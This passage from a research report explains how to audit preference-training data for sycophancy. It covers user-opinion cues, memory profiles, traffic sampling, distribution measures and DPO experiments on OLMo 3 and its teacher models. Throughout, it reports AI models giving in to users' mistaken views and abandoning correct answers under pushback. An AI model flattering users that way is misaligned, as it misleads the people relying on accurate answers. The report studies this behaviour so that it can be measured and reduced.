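Some of these omissions probably lower the share of cues. People say less about themselves when they know strangers will read what they write, a limitation that Paruchuri and colleagues acknowledge. The donors' names could have served as identity cues, but a script removed them before the histories reached the researchers. Others probably raise it. Office workers write many routine requests, but only 18.5% of the Indian donors' conversations were about work, compared with the 27% that OpenAI reports worldwide.

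LMSYS-Chat-1M is particularly hard to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes its conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, because its users came to evaluate models. WildChat reflects real needs more closely. Someone testing a model has little reason to mention a sincere belief, but may include a false premise to see whether the model notices. A count from LMSYS-Chat-1M could therefore underestimate how often real users state opinions and overestimate how often they rely on mistaken premises.

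The Claude.ai samples leave out traffic from software and agents. When a program sends a model thousands of invoices to sort, the prompts are unlikely to contain anyone's opinion. Including this traffic would lower the overall share of opinionated prompts without changing how often people ask for opinions and advice. A developer assessing the risk of sycophancy towards people should therefore keep the two kinds of traffic separate.

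Heavy users can skew these estimates. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found that story-writing was the most common task in a plain random sample of WildChat, but only because of a few very active users. In a sample that took users' IP addresses into account, requests for explanations were most common. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. In the donated histories, 530 long-term users, or 42% of the donors, contributed 78% of the conversations that the researchers classified.

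The share of opinionated prompts therefore depends on the sampling method. In an invented example, 90 users have 10 conversations each and reveal a view in 10% of them, while 10 heavy users have 200 conversations each and reveal a view in 50%. About 38% of a random sample of conversations would reveal a view, which reflects how often the assistant encounters one. Sampling one conversation per user would lower the share to 14%, which better reflects the typical user. Huang and colleagues sampled conversations, whereas Anthropic's guidance study filtered for unique users, so the 20% and 6% figures differ in sampling method as well as subject matter.

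### Cues that the prompt does not contain

An assistant can also receive cues that the user never typed into the current conversation, because some products add a stored profile or parts of earlier conversations to the model's input. Suppose a user asks, "Should I open a second bakery?" and the profile includes the user's belief that expansion is the only way to save the business. The model's input then indicates which answer would please the user, but someone reading only the prompt would see a neutral question.

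Users rarely ask ChatGPT to keep this information. Zaman and Hoque searched the user message just before each memory update in the donated ChatGPT histories, looking for commands such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowing for misspellings. More than 95% of the updates followed a message with no such command. The search may have missed unusual wordings, so the true share of unrequested updates could be a little lower.

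A stored profile can also be wrong. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory sometimes recorded a temporary symptom as a lasting diagnosis. If a user once mentioned sleeping badly, their profile might then list insomnia, even in conversations about something else. In 2026 OpenAI announced a background process called "dreaming", which builds the memory from many conversations. This may make it harder for users to tell where a detail in their profile came from.

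Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested how strongly profiles and past conversations affect the same 14 models. They used SycoDrift, their set of 3,298 messages written to elicit agreement, each for one of 953 synthetic personas. The models answered every message on its own and again after various kinds of context. The profiles were one paragraph long. The conversations ran to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a short book. Some conversations were in a persona's voice, and others contained only questions and answers about mathematics, science and coding.

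| Context before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching profile only | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a conversation with the same persona | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Conversation with a persona, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another persona's profile only | little change |
| Technical conversation only | −1.45 |

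The effect of a profile depends on whether it fits the user's message. A profile of someone else changed little, so models don't become more agreeable whenever they see a description of a user. But a conversation raised the rate even when it was with another persona. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that social content in a conversation has an effect apart from the facts it reveals about the user.

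The profile mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the message, possibly because the distance weakened its influence. Placing a matching profile before a technical conversation added 3.87 points compared with that conversation alone, while placing it before a conversation with the same persona added 1.82. A conversation with the same persona already reveals much of what the profile contains, which would explain why the profile added least there.

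All 14 models were more likely to agree inappropriately when given a matching profile. The increase ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024. Even without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The average increase of 6.97 points is therefore a poor guide to how any particular assistant will behave, and a developer would have to test the model it intends to release.

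The experiment measures how sensitive models are to profiles, not how often profiles cause sycophancy in real use. The personas are synthetic, and each message was designed for its persona, so a matching profile was always relevant to the question. Real profiles contain many details unrelated to the current request, such as a favourite airline or a child's age. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the experiment a stress test, not an estimate for deployed assistants, whose memories may be sparse or noisy.

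Some evidence suggests that the effect also occurs with real users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), people used a study chatbot and rated how closely responses matched their political views. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the study found that both past interactions and memory profiles increased agreement.

To estimate how often this happens, a developer would need the full input the model received, including the profile. Outside researchers could start with donated histories, which record what ChatGPT saved and when. They could check how often a saved detail is relevant to a later prompt, and how often that prompt would look neutral without the detail.

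## Comparing a dataset's prompt mix with real usage

An auditor can't directly compare published estimates of real use with the shares for a preference dataset. Dolci's 12.8% is the share of prompts that reveal a view, while the 20% for Claude.ai is the share of conversations in which users state a value, and the two teams used different labellers. To find coverage gaps, which are kinds of prompt that are common in real use but rare or absent in the dataset, the auditor has to label samples of real prompts and dataset prompts in the same way. Researchers have compared training prompts with real queries by length, wording and topic, but apparently not yet by how often users state a view or a mistaken premise.

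### Drawing a sample of traffic

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a sampling method they developed at OpenAI to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. The method also suits an audit. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to the sampled message, and had the new model write the next response. An auditor needs only the messages and what came before them, which together correspond to the prompt of a preference pair.

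On average, a conversation with 20 user messages contributes 20 times as many prompts to such a sample as a conversation with one. That is appropriate if the auditor wants to know how often the assistant encounters a cue. But it also brings in many later turns, whereas 96% of Dolci's examples have only one turn. The auditor should record each prompt's position in the conversation, because users can't push back against an answer before they receive one.

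Logs also contain prompts that no person typed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports large families of near-identical prompts in WildChat from bots that generate images or label data. It groups prompts by their first 100 characters and keeps at most five from each group. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) finds huge spikes of templated requests, such as translation jobs, late in the 4.8-million-conversation version of WildChat, and uses only conversations from before September 2024.

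Leaving templated prompts in the usage log lowers the share of opinionated ones, which can make a poor dataset look adequate. If people reveal a view in 30% of the prompts they write, but templates make up 40% of the log, only 18% of all prompts in the log will reveal one. The auditor should use the same rule to remove templates from the dataset, which may contain them too if its developers took prompts from public logs.

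### Labelling both corpora and tabulating the shares

The labeller should see the prompts without the responses. *Value Drifts* (2025) instead labelled the stance of whole conversations, using the same instructions for WildChat and for Alpaca, a collection of machine-written instructions. Most of WildChat was labelled neutral, but when the researchers examined 500 of these neutral examples, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. A user with strong opinions could therefore count as neutral because GPT-3.5 had declined to discuss the subject. An auditor who compared such labels across two corpora could mistake a difference in how often the assistants refused for a difference in how often users held views.

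The same labeller may be more accurate on one corpus than the other, so the auditor still has to estimate its error rates on each. The auditor then counts the prompts by kind of cue, by whether the user's claim is true, and by topic. Five kinds of cue, three truth labels and ten topics make 150 combinations, so a sample of 2,000 prompts would average only about 13 in each. It is more practical to start with a few broad groups and subdivide those that differ between the corpora.

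Whether the user's stated view is correct should be among the first criteria for dividing the prompts. Suppose users state a view in 30% of prompts in both the dataset and real traffic, but that view is wrong in 10% of all traffic prompts and 1% of all dataset prompts. A table with one row for all opinionated prompts would show no difference between the two.

Here is an invented example with three slices:

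| Slice | Share of dataset | Share of traffic | Traffic ÷ dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view | 87% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Correct view | 10% | 20% | 2.0 |
| Mistaken view | 3% | 10% | 3.3 |

### Measuring the difference

The ratio in the last column shows which slices the dataset underrepresents, but not how much they matter. A topic with 0.1% of the traffic and 0.01% of the dataset has a ratio of 10 and may be unimportant. Ratios of small shares are also imprecise. With 1,000 labelled prompts from traffic and 10,000 from the dataset, the 95% interval for the ratio of 3.3 runs from about 2.7 to 4.1, even if every label is right.

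Total variation distance condenses the table into one number. If t is a slice's share of traffic and d its share of the dataset, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |t − d| = ½ (0.17 + 0.10 + 0.07) = 0.17

The auditor would have to replace 17 in every 100 dataset prompts with prompts of another kind to match the traffic. Total variation counts every percentage point equally, so a surplus of recipe prompts adds as much to it as an equal shortage of prompts with mistaken premises. It also changes little when a small category disappears. If the dataset had no prompts with mistaken views and 90% of its prompts had no view, total variation would rise only from 17 points to 20.

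Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is more sensitive to missing slices because it uses the ratios:

KL(traffic ‖ dataset) = Σ t ln(t / d) = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.87) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.10) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.03) ≈ 0.107

The unit is the nat because the calculation uses natural logarithms, and identical mixes give zero. The divergence depends on the order of the two corpora, and from dataset to traffic it is about 0.084. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) uses both directions to compare real users with language models that play users. The divergence from real to simulated users is high when the simulation lacks behaviours that real users show, and the divergence from simulated to real users is high when the simulation adds behaviours that real users don't show. An auditor looking for coverage gaps in a dataset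 therefore needs the divergence from traffic to dataset.

This divergence is infinite if the dataset has no prompts of a kind that occurs in traffic. That is a useful warning, but many analysts, including Mehri and colleagues, avoid infinities by adding a small constant to every category. In the version of the example without mistaken views, adding a third of a prompt to each slice of a 10,000-prompt dataset gives a divergence of about 0.76. This looks like an ordinary measurement, but it depends on the constant and the size of the dataset. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each mix with the average of the two, so it stays finite without a constant. For the original example, it is about 0.023 nats. But it is symmetrical, so it doesn't show whether a kind of prompt is missing or surplus.

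Another approach is to train a classifier to predict which corpus a prompt came from. With equal numbers of prompts from each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the corpora, measured on the classifier's inputs. A classifier given only the three labels in the example could reach 58.5%. One given the full text may do far better for reasons unrelated to users' views. Williams and colleagues had a model classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations, and it seemed to rely largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions. High accuracy therefore shows that two corpora differ, but not how. Accuracy near 50% is reassuring only if the classifier can detect a user's view.

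Two corpora can be compared without labels by measuring the distance between their text embeddings. MAUVE, a common measure, groups the embeddings of both corpora into clusters and compares the share of each corpus that falls in each cluster. The score is near 0 when the corpora hardly overlap and 1 when their shares are the same. The clusters reflect whatever the embeddings represent most strongly, which may be subject matter or style rather than whether a prompt contains an opinion.

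Two random samples from the same source will differ somewhat on all these measures. With three slices like those in the traffic and 1,000 prompts in each sample, chance produces a total variation of about 2 points. With 500 equally common clusters and 5,000 prompts in each sample, it produces about 18 points, more than the real gap in the example. The auditor can find this baseline by splitting the traffic sample at random and measuring the distance between the halves.

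### Similar topics with different cues

Users can usually state a view in a few words without changing the subject of a prompt. "Does homework help children under ten?" and "I think homework is useless for children under ten. What does the research say?" have the same topic and share much of their vocabulary. If a dataset contained only neutral prompts while real users mostly wrote opinionated ones, the dataset could match real usage on every topic and still differ sharply in how often users state a view. Mistaken premises are just as hard to detect by comparing topics, since they share the vocabulary of sound ones.

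Mehri and colleagues give an experimental example of this problem. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, extracted the user's goal from each, and gave the goals to 24 models that played the users, so the simulated conversations matched the real ones in subject by design. When they compared embeddings of the conversations, or of the users' messages alone, all the simulators looked close to real users.

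They then had a language model describe the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how users made requests, reacted to answers and gave background. They embedded these descriptions, sorted them into 500 clusters, and found large differences between simulated and real users. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most realistic simulators, had a Jensen–Shannon divergence from real users of 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by only 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing.

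The descriptions did not record whether users' claims were true, so even this method could miss a shortage of prompts with mistaken premises. Auditors need to label the property they want to measure directly. The experiment also suggests that prompts generated from a list of real topics may not resemble what real users write.

*The Coverage Illusion* (2026) offers a simpler example from a Danish system that answers questions by searching documents. It compared 1,000 real queries with three synthetic sets of the same size. Queries in one synthetic set averaged 6.5 words, close to the 7.0 of real queries, but 94.8% of them were strings of keywords, compared with 40.4% of real ones. In another set, the share of keyword queries was close to the real share, at 39.7%, but the average length was 21.5 words. Checking only one of these properties can therefore miss a large mismatch in the other.

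### Published comparisons of training prompts with usage

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) reports one of the largest comparisons. Seegmiller and Preum divided WildChat's English prompts by date, type of user and region, then compared training prompts from one group with prompts from another in 192 combinations. The types of user differed in when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. The average MAUVE similarity score was 0.54 across time, 0.61 across types of user and 0.05 across regions, while random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

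They also measured the consequences by fine-tuning three base models on these groups, using OpenAI models' logged responses as the answers to imitate. GPT-4o judged each resulting model's answers to the target group's prompts against those of a model whose training data included that group. Models trained on earlier prompts lost about 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on a different type of user lost about 87% and won 2%.

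The measured shift between types of user was therefore smaller than the shift over time, but it came with a much larger loss. This may be partly because the competing models in the comparisons over time had trained on some of the same early months. The logged responses also came from various OpenAI models, so the groups may have differed in their answers as well as their prompts. Either way, an auditor can't infer from a MAUVE score how much harm a mismatch will do.

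Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 representative pairs of prompts for each kind of division. Later prompts tended to be longer and to include more formatting instructions, and heavy users relied more on templates. These observations help explain the scores, but they don't show whether users stated more views or made more mistakes.

*Search Arena* (2025) compares its 24,000 conversations between users and web-searching models with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Conversations in the two collections had similar numbers of turns, but WildChat's prompts were longer. Neither finding indicates the risk of sycophancy, because a prompt of any length can be neutral or contain a mistaken premise.

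*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) tests whether real prompts work better than synthetic ones for preference training. The researchers had the same 8-billion-parameter model respond to LMSYS prompts and to synthetic prompts, then trained on the resulting pairs. Across three runs, training on real prompts led to higher average rewards and win rates on other LMSYS prompts. This supports matching a dataset to its intended use in general, but it would not reassure an auditor about sycophancy, because a judge that favoured agreement would also score a more sycophantic model higher.

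*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares synthetic test questions for a document-search system with questions that people submitted in a survey before its launch. Nearly half of the survey questions needed live information or an explicit refusal, which standard synthetic tests do not cover. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the survey questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones. Like these scores, an average agreement gap depends on the mix of prompts.

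### Reweighting the pairs

An auditor can estimate the agreement gap for traffic by giving each pair a weight of t/d, the ratio for its slice. Suppose the gaps in the invented dataset are 0 for prompts without a view, 0.25 for correct views and 0.20 for mistaken ones. The averages are

Dataset: 0.87 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.031

Traffic: 0.70 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.070

The annotators' choices are the same in both calculations, but the average more than doubles because opinionated prompts make up 30% of the traffic, compared with 13% of the dataset.

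Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, since a few pairs then have a large influence on it. Survey statisticians express this as an effective sample size, using a formula by Leslie Kish. For a dataset of n pairs, each with weight w, it is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = n / Σ(t²/d)

In the example, the sum in the last expression is 0.563 + 0.400 + 0.333 = 1.297, so 10,000 pairs are equivalent to about 7,700 pairs drawn directly from traffic.

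Kish's formula assumes that results vary equally in every slice, which is too optimistic here. Prompts without a user opinion always contribute zero to the agreement gap, so all the uncertainty in the gap comes from the 1,300 opinionated pairs. A sample of 10,000 pairs from traffic would contain 3,000 opinionated pairs. If half the pairs in both opinionated slices are mixed, the dataset measures the gap only about as precisely as 4,000 pairs from traffic would.

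Reweighting can change the sign of an average. Blank and colleagues found an overall gap of −0.010 in Dolci. If the auditor weights Dolci's true, false and neutral prompts by the invented traffic shares, and leaves out the views without a true or false label, the gap becomes 0.20 × 0.253 + 0.10 × (−0.371), or about +0.014. Each pair with a true view then has a weight of about 9, and Kish's formula gives the dataset's 260,000 pairs an effective sample size of roughly 96,000. The gap for mistaken users is still −0.371, and the auditor should report it alongside the average.

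A developer can also weight the data during training, but matching traffic may then be the wrong goal. If real users are usually right, matching traffic gives more weight to pairs in which the agreeing response should win, which increases the risk of overgeneralization. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead advise developers to balance slices by validity, openness and content, so that rewards for agreement are not concentrated where users need correction. This could mean giving prompts with mistaken premises more weight than their share of traffic.

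Two other papers choose weights by their effect on the trained model. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights about 155,000 votes from Arena users so that a reward model performs better on a chosen target set, such as prompts that need expert knowledge. A developer could instead choose prompts with mistaken premises as the target set. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) first trains a reward model and estimates how a measured bias would change if particular pairs counted more or less, then adjusts the weights to reduce the bias and trains again. Both methods require the dataset to contain pairs that are worth giving more weight.

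### What reweighting cannot fix

If the dataset has no prompts with a mistaken view, reweighting cannot make up for their absence. In the invented example, prompts with a correct view would still contribute 0.05 to the average for traffic. The gap for mistaken views could be anything from −1 to 1, so the average could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.15. Software that drops the empty slice and rescales the other weights would report 0.056 without showing this uncertainty.

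A slice with very few prompts is hardly better than an empty one. If only five of 10,000 prompts contained mistaken premises, each would need a weight of 200 for the five to represent 10% of the traffic, and the effective sample size under Kish's formula would fall below 500. If the annotator of one mixed pair had chosen the other response, the average would change by 0.04, which is more than half of the 0.070 in the original example.

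Even a slice with many examples can mislead if its annotators judge differently from real users. Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differed sharply on moral conversations with an invalid claim. If real users' choices would produce a gap of 0.50 for mistaken views instead of the annotators' 0.20, the average gap across real traffic would be 0.10 instead of 0.070. The auditor can't detect this difference from the annotators' choices, whatever weights they use.

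Prompts within a slice may also differ from those in real traffic. For contested claims in Chatbot Arena, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a margin of +18.8 points when users were closed to disagreement and +6.0 when they were moderately open to it. If traffic contains more closed users than the dataset, weighting the slices only by the truth of users' claims will leave the estimate too low. Dividing the slices further by openness would help, but each slice would contain fewer pairs.

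The responses may be unrepresentative too. Slice weights adjust only the mix of prompts, so they can't correct for responses from outdated models or for pairs where both responses agree with the user.

### Incomplete and changing traffic

Developers do not have a complete record of their own traffic. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, employees, business accounts and traffic from software, and, for technical reasons, conversations with file attachments. An audit with the same exclusions could miss many requests for feedback on the user's own work, since people often attach the essay or business plan they want the assistant to judge.

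The prompt mix also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour they tracked, rates varied more within one model's lifetime than from one model to the next. They suggest that the most recent traffic may predict future behaviour better than a long history, though changes to the system's instructions complicate this. Their figures measure models' behaviour, not prompts, so the share of opinionated prompts could be more stable. An auditor can check this by labelling a separate sample for each month and reporting the range.

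Changing the assistant can also change what users write. Users push back partly because an answer is wrong or unwelcome, so logs from an older model contain disputes over that model's answers. If the new model makes different mistakes, users will dispute different things. Old logs are more reliable for opening messages, because users write those before they see an answer.

Privacy limits what a developer can share, but an auditor does not need the text of users' conversations to compare a dataset's prompts with real usage or to reweight them. A table showing the share of conversations with each combination of relevant labels is enough. Separate totals for each label are not enough, because if 10% of prompts concern health and 10% contain a mistaken premise, the share that do both could be anything from zero to 10%. Summaries that omit groups with few conversations can also make a rare combination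 look absent. The simplest solution is for the developer to run the auditor's labeller on its own traffic and publish the combined table.

Outside researchers usually have only public chat logs. Williams and colleagues tested how well one such log, WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024, could substitute for recent ChatGPT traffic. They had three GPT-5 models answer the last user message in 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The WildChat estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

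If estimates of user cues from public logs had errors of that size, a measured share of 10% for mistaken premises could correspond to a true share between about 4% and 24%, or 1.4 to 8 times the dataset's 3%. An outside auditor can rely less on any one log by labelling several with different kinds of users. If mistaken premises are rarer in the dataset than in every log, that is stronger evidence of a coverage gap than the ratio from any single log.

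## What models learn from preference data with few opinionated prompts

A shortage of opinionated prompts in a preference dataset doesn't show that a model trained on it will be sycophantic. Blank and colleagues ran the most detailed training experiments on this question and traced a large rise in sycophancy to the models that wrote the responses. Their main comparison kept the prompts fixed, so it can't show how much the shortage matters.

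### When optimization raises agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives the condition under which training a model against a reward makes it agree more with mistaken users. It defines an agreement score, A(x, y), from 0 to 1, for how strongly response y endorses the view that prompt x conveys, whether or not that view is true. The set X_false contains the prompts that convey a false view, openly or through their framing. A model's sycophancy, S, is its average agreement score on prompts from X_false.

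The theory takes the reward r(x, y) as given and asks which model earns the most reward while staying close to the base model, π₀. A number λ sets the optimization pressure, which is how far training may move the model in pursuit of reward. (The paper calls it β, but in DPO a larger β holds the model closer to its starting point.) The solution multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

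π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(λr(x, y)) / Z

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a single prompt, the expected agreement score changes by

Cov(A, e^(λr)) / Z

The covariance is over the base model's responses, and it is positive if responses that agree with the user tend to have higher values of e^(λr). Sycophancy rises exactly when the average of this change over X_false is positive.

If every response either agrees or doesn't, the formula becomes

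change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base model's probability of agreeing, m₁ is the average of e^(λr) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ is the average over the others. Suppose a base model agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time, every agreeing response earns half a point more than every correction, and λ is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and the rate rises to 52%. If the base model had agreed only 2% of the time, the same reward would raise the rate to just 3.3%. A model that already resists a false belief is hard to move.

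Under weak optimization, the condition reduces to whether agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than corrections. Under strong optimization, a few very high rewards can matter more than the mean. In another invented example, every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and 10% score 4. Agreeing responses have the lower mean, 0.4, so at λ = 0.1 training makes agreement rarer. But at λ = 1, m₁ is about 6.4 and m₀ about 2.7, so training makes agreement more common. An auditor who compared only mean scores would miss this increase. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, has the same problem because a larger N gives more weight to the top scores.

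### What the theory implies for missing prompts

The theorem depends on the reward for responses to prompts in X_false, whatever its source. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* traces a reward that favors agreement to a bias in the annotators' preferences. In its experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behavior in every configuration. But if a preference dataset contains no prompts with false views, its annotators never chose between endorsing a false view and correcting it. The reward on X_false then depends on how the reward model generalizes from other prompts. The theorem does not address this case directly, so the implications below are inferences from it.

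A reward model that has learned to recognize correct answers to neutral questions may also prefer corrections when the user is wrong. Training would then reduce sycophancy even if the data had no opinionated prompts. If the reward model has instead overgeneralized from examples where the user is right, training would make sycophancy worse. If it has learned neither, m₁ and m₀ are about equal and sycophancy stays at the level set by earlier training. The theorem allows all three outcomes, so a coverage gap makes the result harder to predict but doesn't make a bad result the most likely one.

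The theorem also assumes that the developer can choose the best distribution of responses separately for every possible prompt x. Real training adjusts one set of weights using a limited list of prompts. If the reinforcement learning prompts contain no false views either, the model's behavior on X_false can change only as a side effect of training on other prompts.

The condition can't predict what DPO will do, because DPO's implicit reward is calculated from the trained model's own probabilities. The reward meets the condition for a prompt exactly when the model has already become more likely to agree with the user on that prompt. The only way to find out what DPO does with a dataset that lacks opinionated prompts is to train a model on it.

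### OLMo 3 and its teachers

Blank and colleagues tested models with 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, choosing ones that all 49 models in the study answered correctly. The user then disputed each correct answer in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The main measure is the share of correct answers that the model changed to a wrong one, averaged over the 11 challenges. Six further challenges also named a specific wrong option.

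They applied this test after each stage of training for OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For both models, the last stage is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check.

| Model | Pushback | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | disputes the answer | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
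| OLMo 3 7B | names a wrong option | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | disputes the answer | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B | names a wrong option | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |

The first row seems to strongly support the training claim. OLMo 3 gave in to users far more often after DPO on Dolci, even though none of the dataset's 11 factual corrections from users included an example of giving in.

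To find the cause, Blank and colleagues first trained on the two main parts of Dolci separately. Training on the 125,000 pairs written by a large model, Qwen3-32B, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, gave a rate of 38.1% in the paper's detailed results (its main text gives 35%). Training on the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged gave 21.1%.

They then kept the prompts from the first part and replaced the responses. They called the models that wrote the responses "teachers" and the model in training the "student". The teachers came from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, and both teachers in a pair always came from the same family. The student was always OLMo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, with a starting rate of 12.5%. These are some of the results, with each teacher's own rate in brackets:

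| Teacher for chosen responses | Teacher for rejected responses | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

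Students trained on the same prompts gave way at rates from 0.2% to 38.1% across the pairs of teachers. The shortage of pushback in Dolci was therefore not enough on its own to make a student give way more often.

Blank and colleagues found that they could predict much of the variation from ln(s_C / s_R), the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates, where C is the teacher for the chosen responses and R the teacher for the rejected ones (R² = 0.76). They used a logarithm because DPO's implicit reward is also the logarithm of a ratio. When one teacher writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)), where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the teachers assign to response y. The student can raise this reward by becoming more like C and less like R in general, including in ways unrelated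 to the quality of the answers. If C gives way more readily than R, the student can learn that tendency too.

The teachers also differ in size, so sycophancy may not be the only difference that matters. Across the 16 pairs in the paper's detailed results, the logarithm of the ratio of the teachers' sizes predicts the student's rate about as well as the ratio of their sycophancy does (R² is about 0.8 for both, calculated for this comparison). The two explanations predict different results for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, because the larger model is slightly less sycophantic. When the larger model wrote the chosen responses, the student's rate almost doubled, as the size explanation predicts. But in OLMo 2, where the larger model is also less sycophantic, the student's rate was higher when the smaller model wrote the chosen responses. The experiments clearly show that the choice of teachers matters,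 but it is less clear which property of the teachers is responsible.

Swapping the teachers is not a practical remedy either. The student with a rate of 0.6% under simple pushback had learned to prefer a very weak model's responses. Its accuracy on the full set of MMLU questions fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because about a fifth of its replies contained no readable answer. It still gave way in 81.7% of cases when the user named a wrong option. A low rate under simple pushback may therefore mean only that a model tends to repeat its last answer.

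Six other methods that learn from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses also showed the effect, so it was not specific to DPO. Their rates were between 32.4% and 44.5%, although one method produced a model that often failed to give a readable answer. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21.3%. Imitating Qwen3-32B therefore explains at most part of the rise, and pushing the student away from the rejected responses appears to increase it further.

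### Searching for the responsible pairs

If a small group of bad pairs had caused the rise, removing them should have reversed it. Blank and colleagues looked for such a group with probe-based data attribution. This method first averages the change in OLMo 3's internal activations on the test questions from before DPO to after it, which gives a vector for the change in behavior. It then calculates a vector for each training pair from the difference between the activations on the chosen and rejected responses. Pairs whose vectors point in the same direction as the change in behavior are treated as possible causes.

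Removing up to 60,000 pairs, nearly a quarter of the Dolci dataset, had little effect on sycophancy. In earlier work on a different unwanted behavior, removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs reduced that behavior by 63%.

A second method, logit-linear selection, starts from an instruction that produces the behavior. Blank and colleagues screened 12 instructions and chose one that begins "You yield to social pressure." On a separate set of questions, it raised OLMo 3's rate of changing its answers from 22.6% to 38.6%. An instruction to be extremely sycophantic had almost no effect, which shows that a general description of sycophancy can be a poor match for a particular test.

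They scored each pair by how much the instruction increased the probability of the chosen response compared with the rejected one. With OLMo 3's usual training settings, a student trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. With more aggressive settings, the difference was still under three percentage points. Removing the highest-scoring pairs didn't help either. The method did work on Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset whose responses do not come from one strong and one weak teacher. It therefore probably failed on Dolci because of the data.

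Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset. Their results with random subsets support this:

| Random pairs from the Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B part | Student's rate |
|---|---|
| none | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| about 125,000 (all) | 38.1% |

A random subset has roughly the same prompt mix as the whole, so the share of opinionated prompts stayed about the same while the rate tripled. An auditor who measured only that share would have predicted the same result for every row.

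These results are a problem for any audit that relies on finding suspicious pairs, even one that labels every opinionated prompt correctly. A developer could remove every pair in which the chosen response endorses a false view and still train a model that gives in to user pressure. But the filtering experiments only test the effect of pairs that are in the dataset, so they can't show whether the model would have resisted that pressure if Dolci had also contained 10,000 disputes in which the chosen response politely kept to the correct answer.

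### Where the OLMo result does not hold

DPO reduced the rate at which Tülu 3 gave way from 11.4% to 7.0%. A judge model chose the responses in Tülu 3's preference dataset from a larger pool. Blank and colleagues kept the prompts, replaced those responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and trained again from the same starting point. This time the rate rose to 27.0%. The original result shows that preference training does not always increase sycophancy, and the second run confirms on another model that the responses can determine whether sycophancy rises or falls.

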